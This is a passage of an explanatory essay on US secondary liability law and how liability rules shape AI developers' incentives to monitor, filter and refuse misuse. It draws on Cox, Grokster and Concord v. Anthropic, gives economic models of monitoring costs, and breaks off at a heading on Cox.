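# Secondary liability and the incentive to build safeguards into general-purpose AI

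## What is secondary liability, and which AI safeguards can it affect?

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed. American courts have imposed it on employers whose workers injured people and on businesses that helped customers break the law. Plaintiffs now invoke it against companies that build general-purpose AI, meaning models that produce text, code or images on almost any subject. It matters for AI safety because a company's steps against misuse, such as scanning conversations for signs of fraud or banning users, also create evidence that a court may weigh in deciding whether the company is liable.

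Suppose a fraudster with a chatbot subscription asks for emails that look like they come from a small firm's bank, and the model writes them. The firm's bookkeeper believes one and transfers $80,000. The money is gone by the time the police find the fraudster, so the firm sues the developer, the company that built the model and runs it on its own computers.

The firm can allege direct liability, which is responsibility for one's own wrong, by arguing that the developer was careless to release a model that would write such emails, or that it sold a defective product. It can also allege secondary liability, which asks the court to hold the developer responsible for the fraud itself. The fraudster is then the primary wrongdoer, the person whose unlawful act the claim depends on, so the secondary claim fails if the firm cannot prove the fraud. The firm can allege both in one complaint. Open Casebook's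 *Vicarious Liability*, a chapter in a free law school textbook, explains the same distinction in employment. An employer may be negligent in hiring or training a worker, but it may also be liable for the worker's own negligence on the job, however carefully it hired and trained them.

Victims usually pursue the company behind the wrongdoer for practical reasons. One reason, given in another Open Casebook chapter, is that the wrongdoer may have too little money to pay. In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software, the Supreme Court added that when many people misuse a product, suing each of them may be impossible, which leaves the distributor as the only practical target.

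### The main forms

Contributory liability is liability for helping someone else commit a wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted a narrow version for copyright in March 2026, when it held in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider induced infringement, which means actively encouraging it through specific acts, such as advertising an unlawful use. The owner can also prove it by showing that the provider tailored the service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

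Vicarious liability rests on the defendant's relationship to the wrongdoer. In copyright law, it requires the right and ability to supervise the infringer and a direct financial benefit from the infringement. The defendant can be liable without knowing about the infringement.

An employer's liability for its employees is the most common kind of vicarious liability, and it covers only wrongs committed within the scope of the job. Geistfeld (2024) cites a Utah ruling that an employer was not liable for an employee's alleged sexual misconduct, because the acts were not of the general kind the employee had been hired to perform. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that the doctrine does not extend to AI agents (systems that take actions, such as running code or using websites, with little step-by-step human direction). An AI system is not a person, so it cannot be an employee, or an "agent"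 in the older legal sense of a person who acts on another's behalf.

In tort law (the law of civil wrongs), aiding and abetting means knowingly and substantially helping another commit a wrong, with the aim that it succeed. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico's suit against American gun makers, the U.S. Supreme Court required an affirmative act and an intent to facilitate the offense. An ordinary merchant does not become an accomplice just by knowing that some buyers will misuse the goods, and a failure to act rarely counts. The Court was applying criminal-law principles, but Justice Sotomayor, concurring in Cox, described the same intent requirement in civil claims. Our defrauded firm would most likely plead this doctrine, since the copyright rules do not govern fraud.

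### The facts that decide these claims

Courts applying these tests look at the defendant's knowledge, intent, control over the wrongdoer, and financial benefit from the wrong, and at how substantially the defendant helped. Each form of liability requires a different combination of these factors. For example, an aiding-and-abetting claim will usually fail if the defendant didn't know of the wrong, but a vicarious copyright claim can succeed without that knowledge.

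The differences between degrees of knowledge matter for AI. Any developer has general knowledge that some users will attempt fraud. Specific knowledge would be knowing that a particular account is drafting fake bank emails today. Constructive knowledge falls between the two and covers what a party should have known, whether or not it did. Willful blindness means believing that a fact probably exists and deliberately avoiding confirmation, and the law often treats it as knowledge.

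Knowledge can also be evidence of intent. Sotomayor's concurrence gives the example of someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it. A court could find that the giver intended to aid the shooting, even without proof that the giver wanted it to happen. The majority in Cox did not adopt this reasoning for copyright, where knowing that users infringe is not enough for liability. Plaintiffs can still use this reasoning elsewhere in tort law if the knowledge is specific.

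### What each safeguard changes

A safeguard here is any measure that reduces harmful use or behavior. The table lists the common safeguards and the fact each mainly affects. Most of them can help either side in a lawsuit.

| Safeguard | Fact it mainly changes | Use to a plaintiff | Use to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training (teaching a model to decline certain requests) | Intent | Shows that the developer foresaw the misuse | Shows an effort to discourage it |
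| Filters on prompts and outputs | Intent, control | Shows awareness of the problem and a power to block | Shows good faith |
| Monitoring (examining prompts, outputs or agent actions for misuse or misbehavior) | Knowledge | Dates what the developer knew | Rebuts a charge of willful blindness |
| Account bans | Control | Shows a power to stop users | Shows disapproval of the misuse |
| Reports to police or other authorities | Knowledge | Proves awareness of a particular danger | Shows that the developer did not want the wrong to succeed |
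| Pre-release testing | General knowledge | Supplies a written record of known dangers | Shows care |
| Containment (keeping an agent away from outside systems) | Control | Shows that the developer recognized the risk | Limits what the agent can do to others |

Monitoring is the hardest case because it can create evidence that a developer knew about misuse. In the fraud example, suppose an automated system flagged the account on Monday and the emails went out on Wednesday. The firm's lawyers would argue that the developer had two days' warning and failed to act. Without monitoring, the developer could truthfully deny specific knowledge. *Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026), a post on Columbia University's journals site, objects to rules that require actual knowledge because they encourage AI companies to ignore obvious risks. Three weeks after the post appeared, Cox made knowledge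 insufficient for liability in copyright, which removed most of the objection's relevance there. The objection still applies to aiding and abetting and to negligence. Whether a developer would monitor less as a result depends on what monitoring costs and what it prevents.

A developer that switches off its own detection systems will still learn about some misuse from user reports. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes both channels in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts between January and June 2025 and receiving 35,000 appeals. Its stated enforcement options range from a warning to suspension to termination.

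Those bans have opposite effects under different doctrines. In Cox, the Court treated an internet provider's warnings, suspensions and terminations as evidence that it had not induced infringement. Under vicarious liability, a company's power to cut off users helps prove that it has the right and ability to supervise them. Congress has sometimes tried to resolve this conflict with a safe harbor, a statutory defense for those who meet set conditions. The safe harbor in US copyright law requires internet providers to have a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances.

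The absence of a filter can also be evidence against a developer. In Grokster, the Court counted the lack of any filtering effort against the file-sharing companies, though it said that a failure to prevent infringement could not by itself support contributory liability. A developer that installs no filter may therefore look as though it welcomed the misuse, while one that installs a weak filter has conceded that it saw the problem. Installing a weak filter seems clearly better than installing none under an intent test, but less clearly so in a negligence suit, where the plaintiff can argue that the developer recognized the danger and then did too little.

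Developers who test a model before release learn about the model rather than about any particular user. Bengio, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that three leading developers had applied stronger safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons. Under the reasoning in the gun makers' case, such general knowledge would not make a developer an accomplice. It could be important in a direct negligence claim, however, because it shows that the developer could foresee the harm.

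### Hosted and open-weight models

The number of these safeguards a developer can use depends on how it releases the model. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and users reach it over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. They can then run the model where the developer cannot monitor its use.

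The provider of a hosted model can check customers' identities, watch for misuse, enforce a usage policy, and patch or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Users of an open-weight model can also switch off any filter that comes with it and retrain the model to remove its refusals. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models altered in this way.

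A developer that releases a model's weights therefore gives up control of the model and most knowledge of what particular users do with it. This weakens a vicarious liability claim and leaves a plaintiff alleging aiding and abetting with little evidence connecting the developer to any single crime. The file-sharing software in Grokster similarly had no central server, and the appeals court found no vicarious liability because the companies neither monitored nor controlled their users. A plaintiff can still challenge the developer's conduct up to release, including its marketing, its test results and its decision to publish the weights at all. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that this decision is irreversible.

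Some safeguards survive the release of a model's weights. A developer can remove hazardous material from the training data, train the model to resist tampering, or release it in stages and watch how people use it before publishing the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, data filtering has markedly reduced some models' knowledge of biological hazards, but one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the most advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary systems.

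Control may also be divided between a model's developer and its deployer, the party that puts the model to use in a product or business. In the fraud example, the developer is both. If a bank or retailer had built its own chatbot on the developer's model, the deployer might know the customer's name while the developer saw only prompts. A court would have to ask what each knew and could have stopped.

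### Why general-purpose models fit the tests badly

Nearly everything a general-purpose model can do has lawful uses. A model that can imitate a bank's emails can also draft real ones for the bank, or write the fake ones that companies send to train their staff. So a claim that the developer tailored the model to crime will almost always fail, unless someone has built or retrained the system for a criminal purpose. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* makes the stronger claim that a fixed "intended use" loses its meaning when a system's capabilities keep changing. That may be an overstatement, since developers do publish usage policies that prohibit some uses. But a policy covering millions of possible tasks is much weaker evidence of purpose than the design of a single-purpose tool.

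A model resembles an ordinary product, such as the video recorder in the Supreme Court's 1984 *Sony* case, because it has many lawful uses. But the provider of a hosted model stays involved after the sale. It processes every request, and it can change the model or close an account at any time. It can also see far more than an internet provider such as Cox, which knew which subscriber's connection someone had used to infringe but could not tell one person on that connection from another. A hosted chatbot's provider can examine both the request and the model's answer. A hosted model therefore fits partly under precedents about sellers and carriers and partly under those about supervisors.

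### How far a lawsuit has to go before anyone is liable

A judge who "allows" a suit against an AI company, as news reports often put it, has not found the company at fault, though readers can easily think so. An American civil case begins when the plaintiff files a complaint and serves a copy on the defendant, according to the U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* guide. The defendant then either answers or moves to dismiss. A common ground for dismissal, listed in another U.S. Courts guide, is that the complaint states no claim the law recognizes.

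A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss has not yet heard any evidence. The judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they plausibly amount to a legal wrong. Denying the motion only allows the plaintiff to go on and try to prove those allegations. In Mexico's suit against gun makers, a trial judge dismissed the case, an appeals court revived it, and the Supreme Court ruled that it could not proceed. No court decided whether the manufacturers had done what Mexico alleged.

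If the suit survives a motion to dismiss, it moves to discovery, in which each side obtains evidence from the other. Discovery typically takes three to five months, according to an outline of federal lawsuits from Chicago-Kent College of Law. During this stage the plaintiff's lawyers can obtain an AI developer's monitoring logs, test results and internal messages about risky users, so losing the motion to dismiss can harm even a company that expects to win the case. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling the court can make without a trial if the important facts are not in real dispute. Many cases settle along the way, which leaves the legal question unanswered.

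Only a judgment for the plaintiff, at trial or before it, establishes liability, and higher courts can reverse that judgment. The jury in Cox found the company liable on both contributory and vicarious theories and awarded $1 billion. The appeals court threw out the vicarious finding and the damages, and the Supreme Court later reversed the contributory finding.

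## How can a liability rule make monitoring cost more than it saves?

A developer can lose money by monitoring if the law makes it pay for misuse it knows about but not for misuse it never looked for. Suppose, hypothetically, that people use a hosted model to commit 1,000 frauds a year, each of which costs its victim $50,000. Monitoring would cost the developer $2 million a year. It would detect 600 frauds and stop 400 of them. The other 200 would go ahead because the developer learned of them too late, or because it closed an account and the fraudster opened another. The remaining 400 frauds would go unnoticed.

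Monitoring cuts the victims' losses from $50 million a year to $30 million and costs the developer $2 million a year. The total cost to society therefore falls by $18 million, to $32 million. The value of monitoring to the developer depends on which frauds the developer has to pay for.

### Why make a third party pay?

Economists usually begin the case for secondary liability with wrongdoers who are judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay damages. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. An accountant, for example, can refuse to approve a company's books, and the provider of a hosted model can refuse a prompt or close an account.

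According to Kraakman's 1998 survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, secondary liability is more likely to be efficient when the third party can pay and can monitor or control the wrongdoer. Holding a third party liable when it cannot monitor the wrongdoer is unlikely to reduce accidents. It may make them more likely, because the wrongdoer then expects to pay less of the damages.

Wrongdoers may also go elsewhere. Kraakman says that whether gatekeeping works against deliberate wrongs depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can find someone less scrupulous to deal with. If half of the 400 frauds that monitoring stops go ahead on another company's model, monitoring prevents only 200 and the gain to society falls from $18 million to $8 million. If nine-tenths do, the gain disappears. The first developer's exposure to liability still falls by $20 million, because it no longer has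 any part in those frauds. This is a serious objection where capable open-weight models are available, because a fraudster can run one with no gatekeeper.

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability makes sense only where adding it to the liability of individuals and their companies deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this is very hard to show. The post concerns corporate fraud, where there is usually a company to sue, so its objection has less force when the wrongdoer is an anonymous chatbot user.

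*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts from the opposite concern, that a liability rule can lead to too little spending on prevention. An AI product may involve a model developer, a deployer, suppliers of software tools and a human supervisor, and several of them may be able to reduce the same harm. If the rule exempts any of them from liability, that party has less reason to pay for safeguards.

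### The example under six rules

The table shows what the developer would pay each year under six simplified rules. It assumes that every victim with a valid claim sues and wins, and that damages equal the victim's loss. Real doctrines are more complicated, and later sections examine which of these rules American courts come closest to applying.

| The developer is liable for | Cost without monitoring | Cost with monitoring | What monitoring does for the developer |
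|---|---|---|---|
| Every fraud (strict liability) | $50m | $32m | Saves $18m |
| Frauds it knew about and did not stop | $0 | $12m | Costs $12m |
| Frauds it knew about or should have known about, and did not stop | $30m | $12m | Saves $18m |
| Frauds it intended | $0 | $2m | Costs $2m |
| Frauds that reasonable monitoring would have prevented (negligence) | $20m | $2m | Saves $18m |
| Every fraud, but only if it keeps control of the model | $50m if hosted; $0 if it gives up control | $32m if hosted | Saves $18m if hosted, but giving up control saves another $32m |

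Under strict liability, which does not require fault, the developer pays for every fraud, including those it could not have prevented. Monitoring prevents 400 frauds at a cost of $2 million and saves the developer $20 million in damages, for a net saving of $18 million.

A rule based on actual knowledge reverses the result. A developer that does not monitor knows of no particular fraud and pays nothing. One that monitors pays $10 million for the 200 frauds it detected but failed to stop, plus the cost of monitoring. Even if it stopped all 600 frauds it detected, it would be $2 million worse off than if it had not monitored. The rule therefore discourages monitoring, although a developer that monitors anyway still has a reason to act on what it finds, because each additional fraud it stops saves it $50,000.

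Constructive knowledge removes the advantage of not monitoring only if the court decides that monitoring would have revealed enough of the fraud. The $30 million figure assumes a court would decide that reasonable monitoring would have revealed 600 frauds and would hold the developer liable for all of them, including 200 it could not have stopped. If the court thought reasonable monitoring would have revealed only 200, the developer would pay $10 million without monitoring and $12 million with it, so it would again do better not to monitor.

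Under an intent rule, the developer pays no damages whether or not it monitors, because it does not want anyone to commit fraud. Monitoring then costs $2 million and does not reduce its liability. This deters monitoring much less than the $12 million cost under an actual knowledge rule, and a company with other reasons to monitor might accept the smaller cost but not the larger one.

The negligence figures depend on courts recognizing a duty to monitor. If the duty instead arose only once the developer learned of a particular fraud, and courts held it liable for the 200 frauds it learned of but failed to stop, negligence would work just like the actual-knowledge rule. It would cost the developer $0 without monitoring and $12 million with it. Negligence law can therefore encourage monitoring only if the duty begins before the developer knows of the fraud.

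Under strict liability, constructive knowledge and negligence, the developer gains $18 million by monitoring, the same amount that society gains. The rules differ in how much of the remaining harm the developer pays for. Under strict liability, it pays for all $30 million and has to recover that from customers or offer less of the service. Under negligence, a developer that monitors properly pays nothing to the remaining victims, so it may keep selling a risky service that would not be worth offering if it had to cover the full cost.

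The control rule gives a developer a reason to monitor while it hosts the model, but also a reason to stop hosting. If it gives up control by publishing the weights, it owes nothing, and all 1,000 frauds go ahead. Hosting would have to earn it more than $32 million a year to be worth keeping. Linking liability to control makes sense when control is fixed, since there is little point in making someone pay for what they cannot influence, but it works less well when the defendant can choose how much control to have.

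### When monitoring helps victims find the developer

The $18 million saving under strict liability depends on victims being able to trace the frauds to the developer even when it doesn't monitor. That is often unrealistic. Someone who receives a fake bank email usually can't tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all, so the developer's logs may be the only proof.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, analyzed this problem for companies that are strictly liable for deliberate wrongs by their employees. Monitoring deters some employees, which reduces the company's liability. But it also increases the company's liability for the wrongs that still occur, because the authorities are more likely to discover them, for example by subpoenaing the company's records. If the increase is larger than the reduction, the company will not monitor.

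One numerical example assumes that a company must either monitor well or not monitor at all, and that the wrongs bring it no profit. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities have a one in five chance of detecting each wrong, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. Raising the fine does not help, because the company would still expect to pay 50% more in fines if it monitored.

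The same probabilities change the result for the AI developer. Without monitoring, victims would trace a fifth of the 1,000 frauds to the developer, which would pay $10 million in damages. With monitoring, they would trace half of the remaining 600, and the developer would pay $15 million in damages and $2 million for monitoring. Strict liability would then make monitoring $7 million more expensive than doing nothing. If the logs didn't raise the chance of tracing a fraud above one in five, monitoring would save the developer $2 million.

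Arlen and Kraakman distinguish policing measures, which make a wrong easier to detect, from preventive measures, which make it harder to commit without making it easier to detect. Strict liability works well for preventive measures because the company knows its business better than a court does and can choose the cheapest way to reduce harm. Refusal training is preventive because a model that declines to write a fraudulent email creates no new evidence about anyone. Monitoring, investigations and reports to police are policing. A filter could be either, depending on whether it records who triggered it. A developer facing strict liability would therefore have reason to spend heavily on refusals and keep as few records as it could.

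A company may also hide what its monitoring finds. Kraakman describes a 1995 analysis by Chu and Qian of employers who are liable only if an employee was negligent. Since the employer often holds the best evidence of that negligence, it has a strong reason to withhold its monitoring records from the court.

For policing, Arlen and Kraakman favor a duty to monitor, with no liability for a company that fulfills it. The company then pays no damages for the additional wrongs it detects. Suppose the fine in their example is twice the cost of monitoring. A company that does not monitor expects to pay one fine, while a company that monitors spends half that amount on monitoring and pays no fine. A duty also makes the monitoring more believable. Employees may doubt that their employer is really reviewing recorded calls if it would only lose by finding something, and users of a chatbot might reason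 the same way.

This solution requires courts to know how much monitoring is appropriate. Companies will monitor too little if courts demand too little, and waste money if courts demand too much. Even courts that are right on average can produce bad results if companies cannot predict their decisions. Arlen and Kraakman think that even a badly specified duty will produce some monitoring, while strict liability may produce none. They prefer a system that combines the two, reducing the penalty for companies that monitor and report but not eliminating it.

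The argument probably applies at least as strongly to AI developers as to employers. An employer can fire a worker and damage their career, whereas a fraudster who loses a chatbot account can open another, so monitoring may deter fraudsters less than it deters workers. However, developers keep some usage records for billing and maintenance, which victims could obtain even if the developer had never looked for fraud. Nobody in this literature has measured how often monitoring logs, rather than other records, allow a victim to trace an AI-assisted crime.

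### Over-blocking and the cost to lawful users

The $18 million gain leaves out any harm that monitoring does to honest customers. Some may have lawful requests refused, and others may dislike having a company examine their conversations. If the service had a million honest customers and monitoring made it worth $18 a year less to each of them, the gain would disappear.

Strict liability can lead a company to ignore the losses other people suffer when it blocks lawful material. Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, explains why with the example of Yale University, whose students used its internet access to reach the music-sharing service Napster. The band Metallica sued Yale in April 2000, and the university blocked Napster immediately afterwards. Yale faced the legal risk, but its students received most of the benefit from the information on its network. A provider in this position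 will block material that is probably lawful, because it risks liability by leaving the material up, while most of the loss from removing it falls on other people.

Suppose a stricter filter would stop 100 more frauds a year but would also refuse 40,000 lawful requests. Each lawful request is worth $200, of which the developer earns $10 and the customer keeps the rest. Society would give up $8 million in lawful use to prevent $5 million in fraud. A strictly liable developer would still choose the stricter filter, because it would save $5 million in damages and lose only $400,000 in income.

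One of Hamdani's proposed responses is to keep strict liability but reduce the penalties. This would work only for a limited group of companies, such as auction sites that earn a share of every sale and so lose money on each listing they remove. The AI developer in the example is not in that group. To keep the developer from over-blocking with the stricter filter, the penalty would have to be below $4,000 per fraud. But at that level the original monitoring, which stops 400 frauds, would cost the developer $2 million and save it less than $1.6 million, so it would have no financial reason to monitor.

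Another response is to have courts or regulators decide how much monitoring a provider should do, so that its own incentives matter less. The courts or regulators would then have to weigh the interests of lawful users. Competition may also help, because providers that over-block could lose customers, but Hamdani concludes that the strength of this pressure varies from market to market. An AI company that charges a flat subscription loses almost nothing when its model refuses one request, but it may lose the subscriber if refusals become common.

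*Indirect Liability for Copyright Infringement* (Landes and Lichtman, 2003) applies economic analysis to the same question in copyright, where the device or service that infringers use often has many honest users too. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) argues that such fears no longer justify a broad immunity for online platforms, because platforms can now use automated monitoring to prevent harm and often profit from the bad actors they host. Cheaper and more accurate monitoring would reduce the losses to lawful users in the example, but the developer would still bear only a small part of them.

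Liability also raises prices, and Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, warns that a price increase may drive away a gatekeeper's law-abiding clients and leave it with the dishonest ones. If the developer recovered its $32 million strict liability bill from a million subscribers, each would pay $32 more a year. A student might cancel over that increase, but a fraudster who expects to take thousands of dollars from each victim would not.

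### How much liability is enough?

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) formally models a platform that connects businesses with users. Some of the businesses are harmful. They gain more from each interaction than safe businesses do, but they cause users losses larger than those gains. The platform charges every business the same price and can pay to audit them. The more it spends on audits, the more harmful businesses it detects and blocks.

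If the harmful businesses can't pay for the damage and the platform isn't liable, the platform does no auditing, because it has no reason to turn away paying customers. Making it liable for part of the harm can induce it to audit, and its effort increases with the amount of liability. Higher prices can also keep harmful businesses off the platform, at lower cost than auditing, but only if those businesses are the first to leave when the price rises. They leave first when they face enough liability of their own, but if they face little, safe businesses leave first, which matches Hamdani's warning.

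The model's less intuitive result is that full liability can lead to too much auditing. Suppose a harmful business gains $6,000 from an interaction that is certain to cause $50,000 of harm, and a safe business gains $1,000. The platform charges $1,000, since a higher price would drive the safe businesses away. Blocking the harmful interaction is worth $44,000 to society, because it prevents $50,000 of harm and gives up a $6,000 gain. The platform gives up only its $1,000 fee, so under full liability blocking is worth $49,000 to it. Reducing its liability to $45,000 brings the two into line. When harmful businesses can pay nothing at all, the general formula is

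*w* = *d* − (*a*<sub>b</sub> − *a*<sub>g</sub>) / *θ*

where *w* is the best level of platform liability, *d* is the harm, *a*<sub>b</sub> and *a*<sub>g</sub> are the gains to a harmful and a safe business, and *θ* is the probability that an interaction with a harmful business causes harm.

This argument for reduced liability depends on counting the harmful business's gain as a benefit to society. Hua and Spier give everyone's gains equal weight, which is reasonable for a seller of cheap but risky goods but much harder to accept for a fraudster, whose gain is the victim's money. If that gain doesn't count, the case for charging the platform less than the full harm disappears. In the baseline model, audits also never block a safe business by mistake, which leaves out the main source of over-blocking.

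Auditing cannot backfire in this model in the way Arlen and Kraakman describe, because the platform pays the same damages for a harm whether or not it had detected the business responsible, and users can always bring their claims. The model supports liability for AI developers only under rules with these two features.

Hua and Spier also find that liability is unnecessary when customers bear all the harm and can see how much auditing a platform does, because they will pay more for a safer platform. Fraud victims aren't the developer's customers, so this exception doesn't apply to them. It is more relevant to a business that buys access to a model and is harmed by the model's mistakes.

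Tsoy (2026) models that situation in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One company provides an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The model lowers their costs, but it sometimes gives bad advice and damages their reputations. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses can pay for further training of their own before they compete for customers. Each addition of safety data reduces accidents by less than the one before.

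Competition generally leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because its safety work benefits all of the businesses and its fees recover only part of that benefit. The provider isn't liable for accidents in the basic model, but an extension that makes it liable gives similar results. Liability gives the provider a direct reason to invest, but it also reduces the profits that make investment worthwhile, and the provider may pass some of the cost on in its fees. A legal safety minimum raises investment in the model, although a strict one could slow adoption or cause the provider to leave the market. An earlier model by Laufer and colleagues found that weak safety regulation could backfire, but Tsoy does not find this.

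These results are useful for thinking about refusal training but have little bearing on monitoring. Safety investment in Tsoy's model means collecting more data and training on it, which gives the provider no information about any particular user. The model also excludes catastrophic risks.

### Other rewards for monitoring, and limits on what a developer can pay

Besides limiting damages, a developer may monitor to avoid bad publicity, satisfy regulators or reassure business customers. *The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022) begins with the reasons platforms have to stop misconduct even without liability. Such benefits could reverse some of the results in the table. The developer would monitor under the intent rule if they were worth more than $2 million a year, and under the actual-knowledge rule if they were worth more than $12 million. A company's decision to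 monitor therefore doesn't show that the law encourages monitoring, since other benefits may outweigh the legal cost.

The table also applies only to a developer that can pay whatever it owes. Under strict liability, a start-up worth $25 million would lose everything whether or not it monitored. It would owe $50 million without monitoring, and with monitoring it would spend $2 million and owe $30 million. In this example, strict liability gives a developer a financial reason to monitor only if it is worth more than $32 million. Under negligence, the same start-up would owe $20 million without monitoring and nothing with it, so it would have a strong financial reason to monitor. Arlen and Kraakman likewise note that duty-based rules may work better when a company could become insolvent. Even under such rules, a developer has no financial reason to spend more on preventing a catastrophe than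 the company itself is worth.

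## Does knowing about misuse make a developer liable?

For more than fifty years, a company in the United States could be liable for copyright infringement that it knew about and contributed to. Lower courts applied rules much like the two knowledge rules in the table above, and in 2025 two of these courts let claims against OpenAI and Anthropic proceed on that basis. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that knowledge is not enough to make a company liable. The older tests still matter, partly because trademark law uses a similar test and because they show how a plaintiff can use an AI company's safeguards against it.

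### The test before 2026

The rule came from *Gershwin Publishing v. Columbia Artists Management*, a 1971 decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. Columbia managed concert performers and helped organize the local associations that put on their concerts. It knew the performers were playing copyrighted music and that nobody would pay for a license. The court held Columbia liable, saying that anyone who knows of infringing activity and "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it is a contributory infringer. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, calls this the standard formulation in the appeals courts until *Cox*.

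Material contribution was often easy to show, since courts counted supplying machinery or goods that made infringement easier, but the appeals courts disagreed about what the defendant had to know. The Second Circuit accepted constructive knowledge, but not a general awareness that infringement was possible. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, usually required actual knowledge of specific infringements or willful blindness to them.

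The Ninth Circuit's best-known version of the test comes from *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com* (2007). Perfect 10 published nude photographs, and Google's image search led people to unlicensed copies on other websites. The court said that the operator of a computer system could be liable if it actually knew that specific infringing material was available through the system, could take "simple measures" to prevent further damage, and kept providing access. Under this test, an operator that knows about infringement could be liable only if it fails to take a simple measure available to it. For an AI developer, such a measure might be blocking a song's lyrics after the publisher has shown that the model reproduces them.

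If companies are liable only for misuse they actually know about, they benefit from not looking for it. Courts have limited that advantage through the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats deliberately avoiding knowledge as equivalent to having it. In *Aimster* (2003), a file-sharing service had encrypted its users' exchanges, so its operator could not see which songs they were copying. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that the operator could not escape liability by preventing itself from knowing.

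The Supreme Court set out a stricter definition of willful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about a deep fryer. The manufacturer had copied a rival's fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Court required deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth, so neither negligence nor recklessness is enough.

This definition leaves a developer plenty of room to remain ignorant. A developer that has never built a tool for detecting copied lyrics has probably taken no deliberate step to avoid learning about copying. One that built the tool, saw it flag thousands of conversations and then switched it off would find that harder to argue. The doctrine therefore gives a company more reason to continue monitoring than to start.

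### The claim that OpenAI had reason to investigate

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. It argued that the companies had infringed its copyrights directly by copying articles to train their models. It also argued that, if the users who got ChatGPT to reproduce articles were the infringers, the companies had contributed to the infringement.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) refused in April to dismiss the alternative claim. Judge Sidney Stein applied the Second Circuit's constructive-knowledge standard rather than the Ninth Circuit standard the companies had argued for. The companies did not dispute that they had materially contributed to any infringement, so he had to decide whether the Times had plausibly alleged that users infringed and that the companies knew or should have known about it.

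The Times had attached more than 100 pages of sample outputs. It also pointed to press reports of users extracting copyrighted text, statements by OpenAI representatives about internal disagreements over copyright, and its own warnings to the companies. Stein concluded that these facts, if true, gave the companies at least a reason to investigate. Stein (2025) applied the same reasoning in *Opinion & Order*, a December 2025 ruling in a suit by the publisher of Mashable and CNET, and repeated that a plaintiff need not show knowledge of specific infringements.

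Almost none of this evidence came from monitoring. A developer that kept no records of its users' conversations would still have received the Times's warnings and could have read about the problem in the newspapers. Under this version of the test, avoiding knowledge gave a developer little protection once the problem was public.

### Guardrails as evidence in Concord v. Anthropic

In a suit that tested the stricter standard, eight music publishers said that Anthropic's Claude reproduced their song lyrics for users. In March 2025 the court dismissed their contributory infringement claim but allowed them to amend it. The publishers had not shown that users infringed or that Anthropic knew about it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers’ AI Copyright Suit* (2025). Alleging that unidentified users might ask for lyrics was not enough, as Loeb & Loeb's *Concord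 Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains.

The publishers' amended complaint relied partly on Anthropic's guardrails, the safeguards that limit Claude's output of copyrighted lyrics. It made four allegations about them:

- Anthropic adopted the guardrails because it had detected specific infringements.
- While improving them, it collected users' prompts and Claude's outputs, including copied lyrics.
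- Whenever a prompt for lyrics triggered a guardrail, Anthropic received a notice.
- It studied how users tried to get around the guardrails and identified cases in which the guardrails had failed.

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (October 2025), Judge Eumi Lee found that the publishers' allegations, if true, plausibly showed that the developer had actual knowledge of specific infringements. Lee therefore did not need the publishers' four other arguments about knowledge. The order did not decide whether merely having reason to know would be enough, a question other judges in the Ninth Circuit had called unsettled.

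The court treated guardrails as evidence of knowledge, but only at a stage of the case when it had to accept the publishers' allegations as true. Anthropic said the allegations were "not true", and the court left that dispute for later.

Most of Anthropic's alleged knowledge came from the records surrounding its guardrails. If it had blocked lyrics and stored nothing, the publishers would have been left mainly with the first allegation. Arlen and Kraakman drew this distinction between preventive measures and policing, but it is hard to maintain in practice because engineers need examples of what a filter missed to improve it. A developer worried about this argument would have had a reason to install a filter and never check whether it worked.

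### What the Supreme Court decided in Cox

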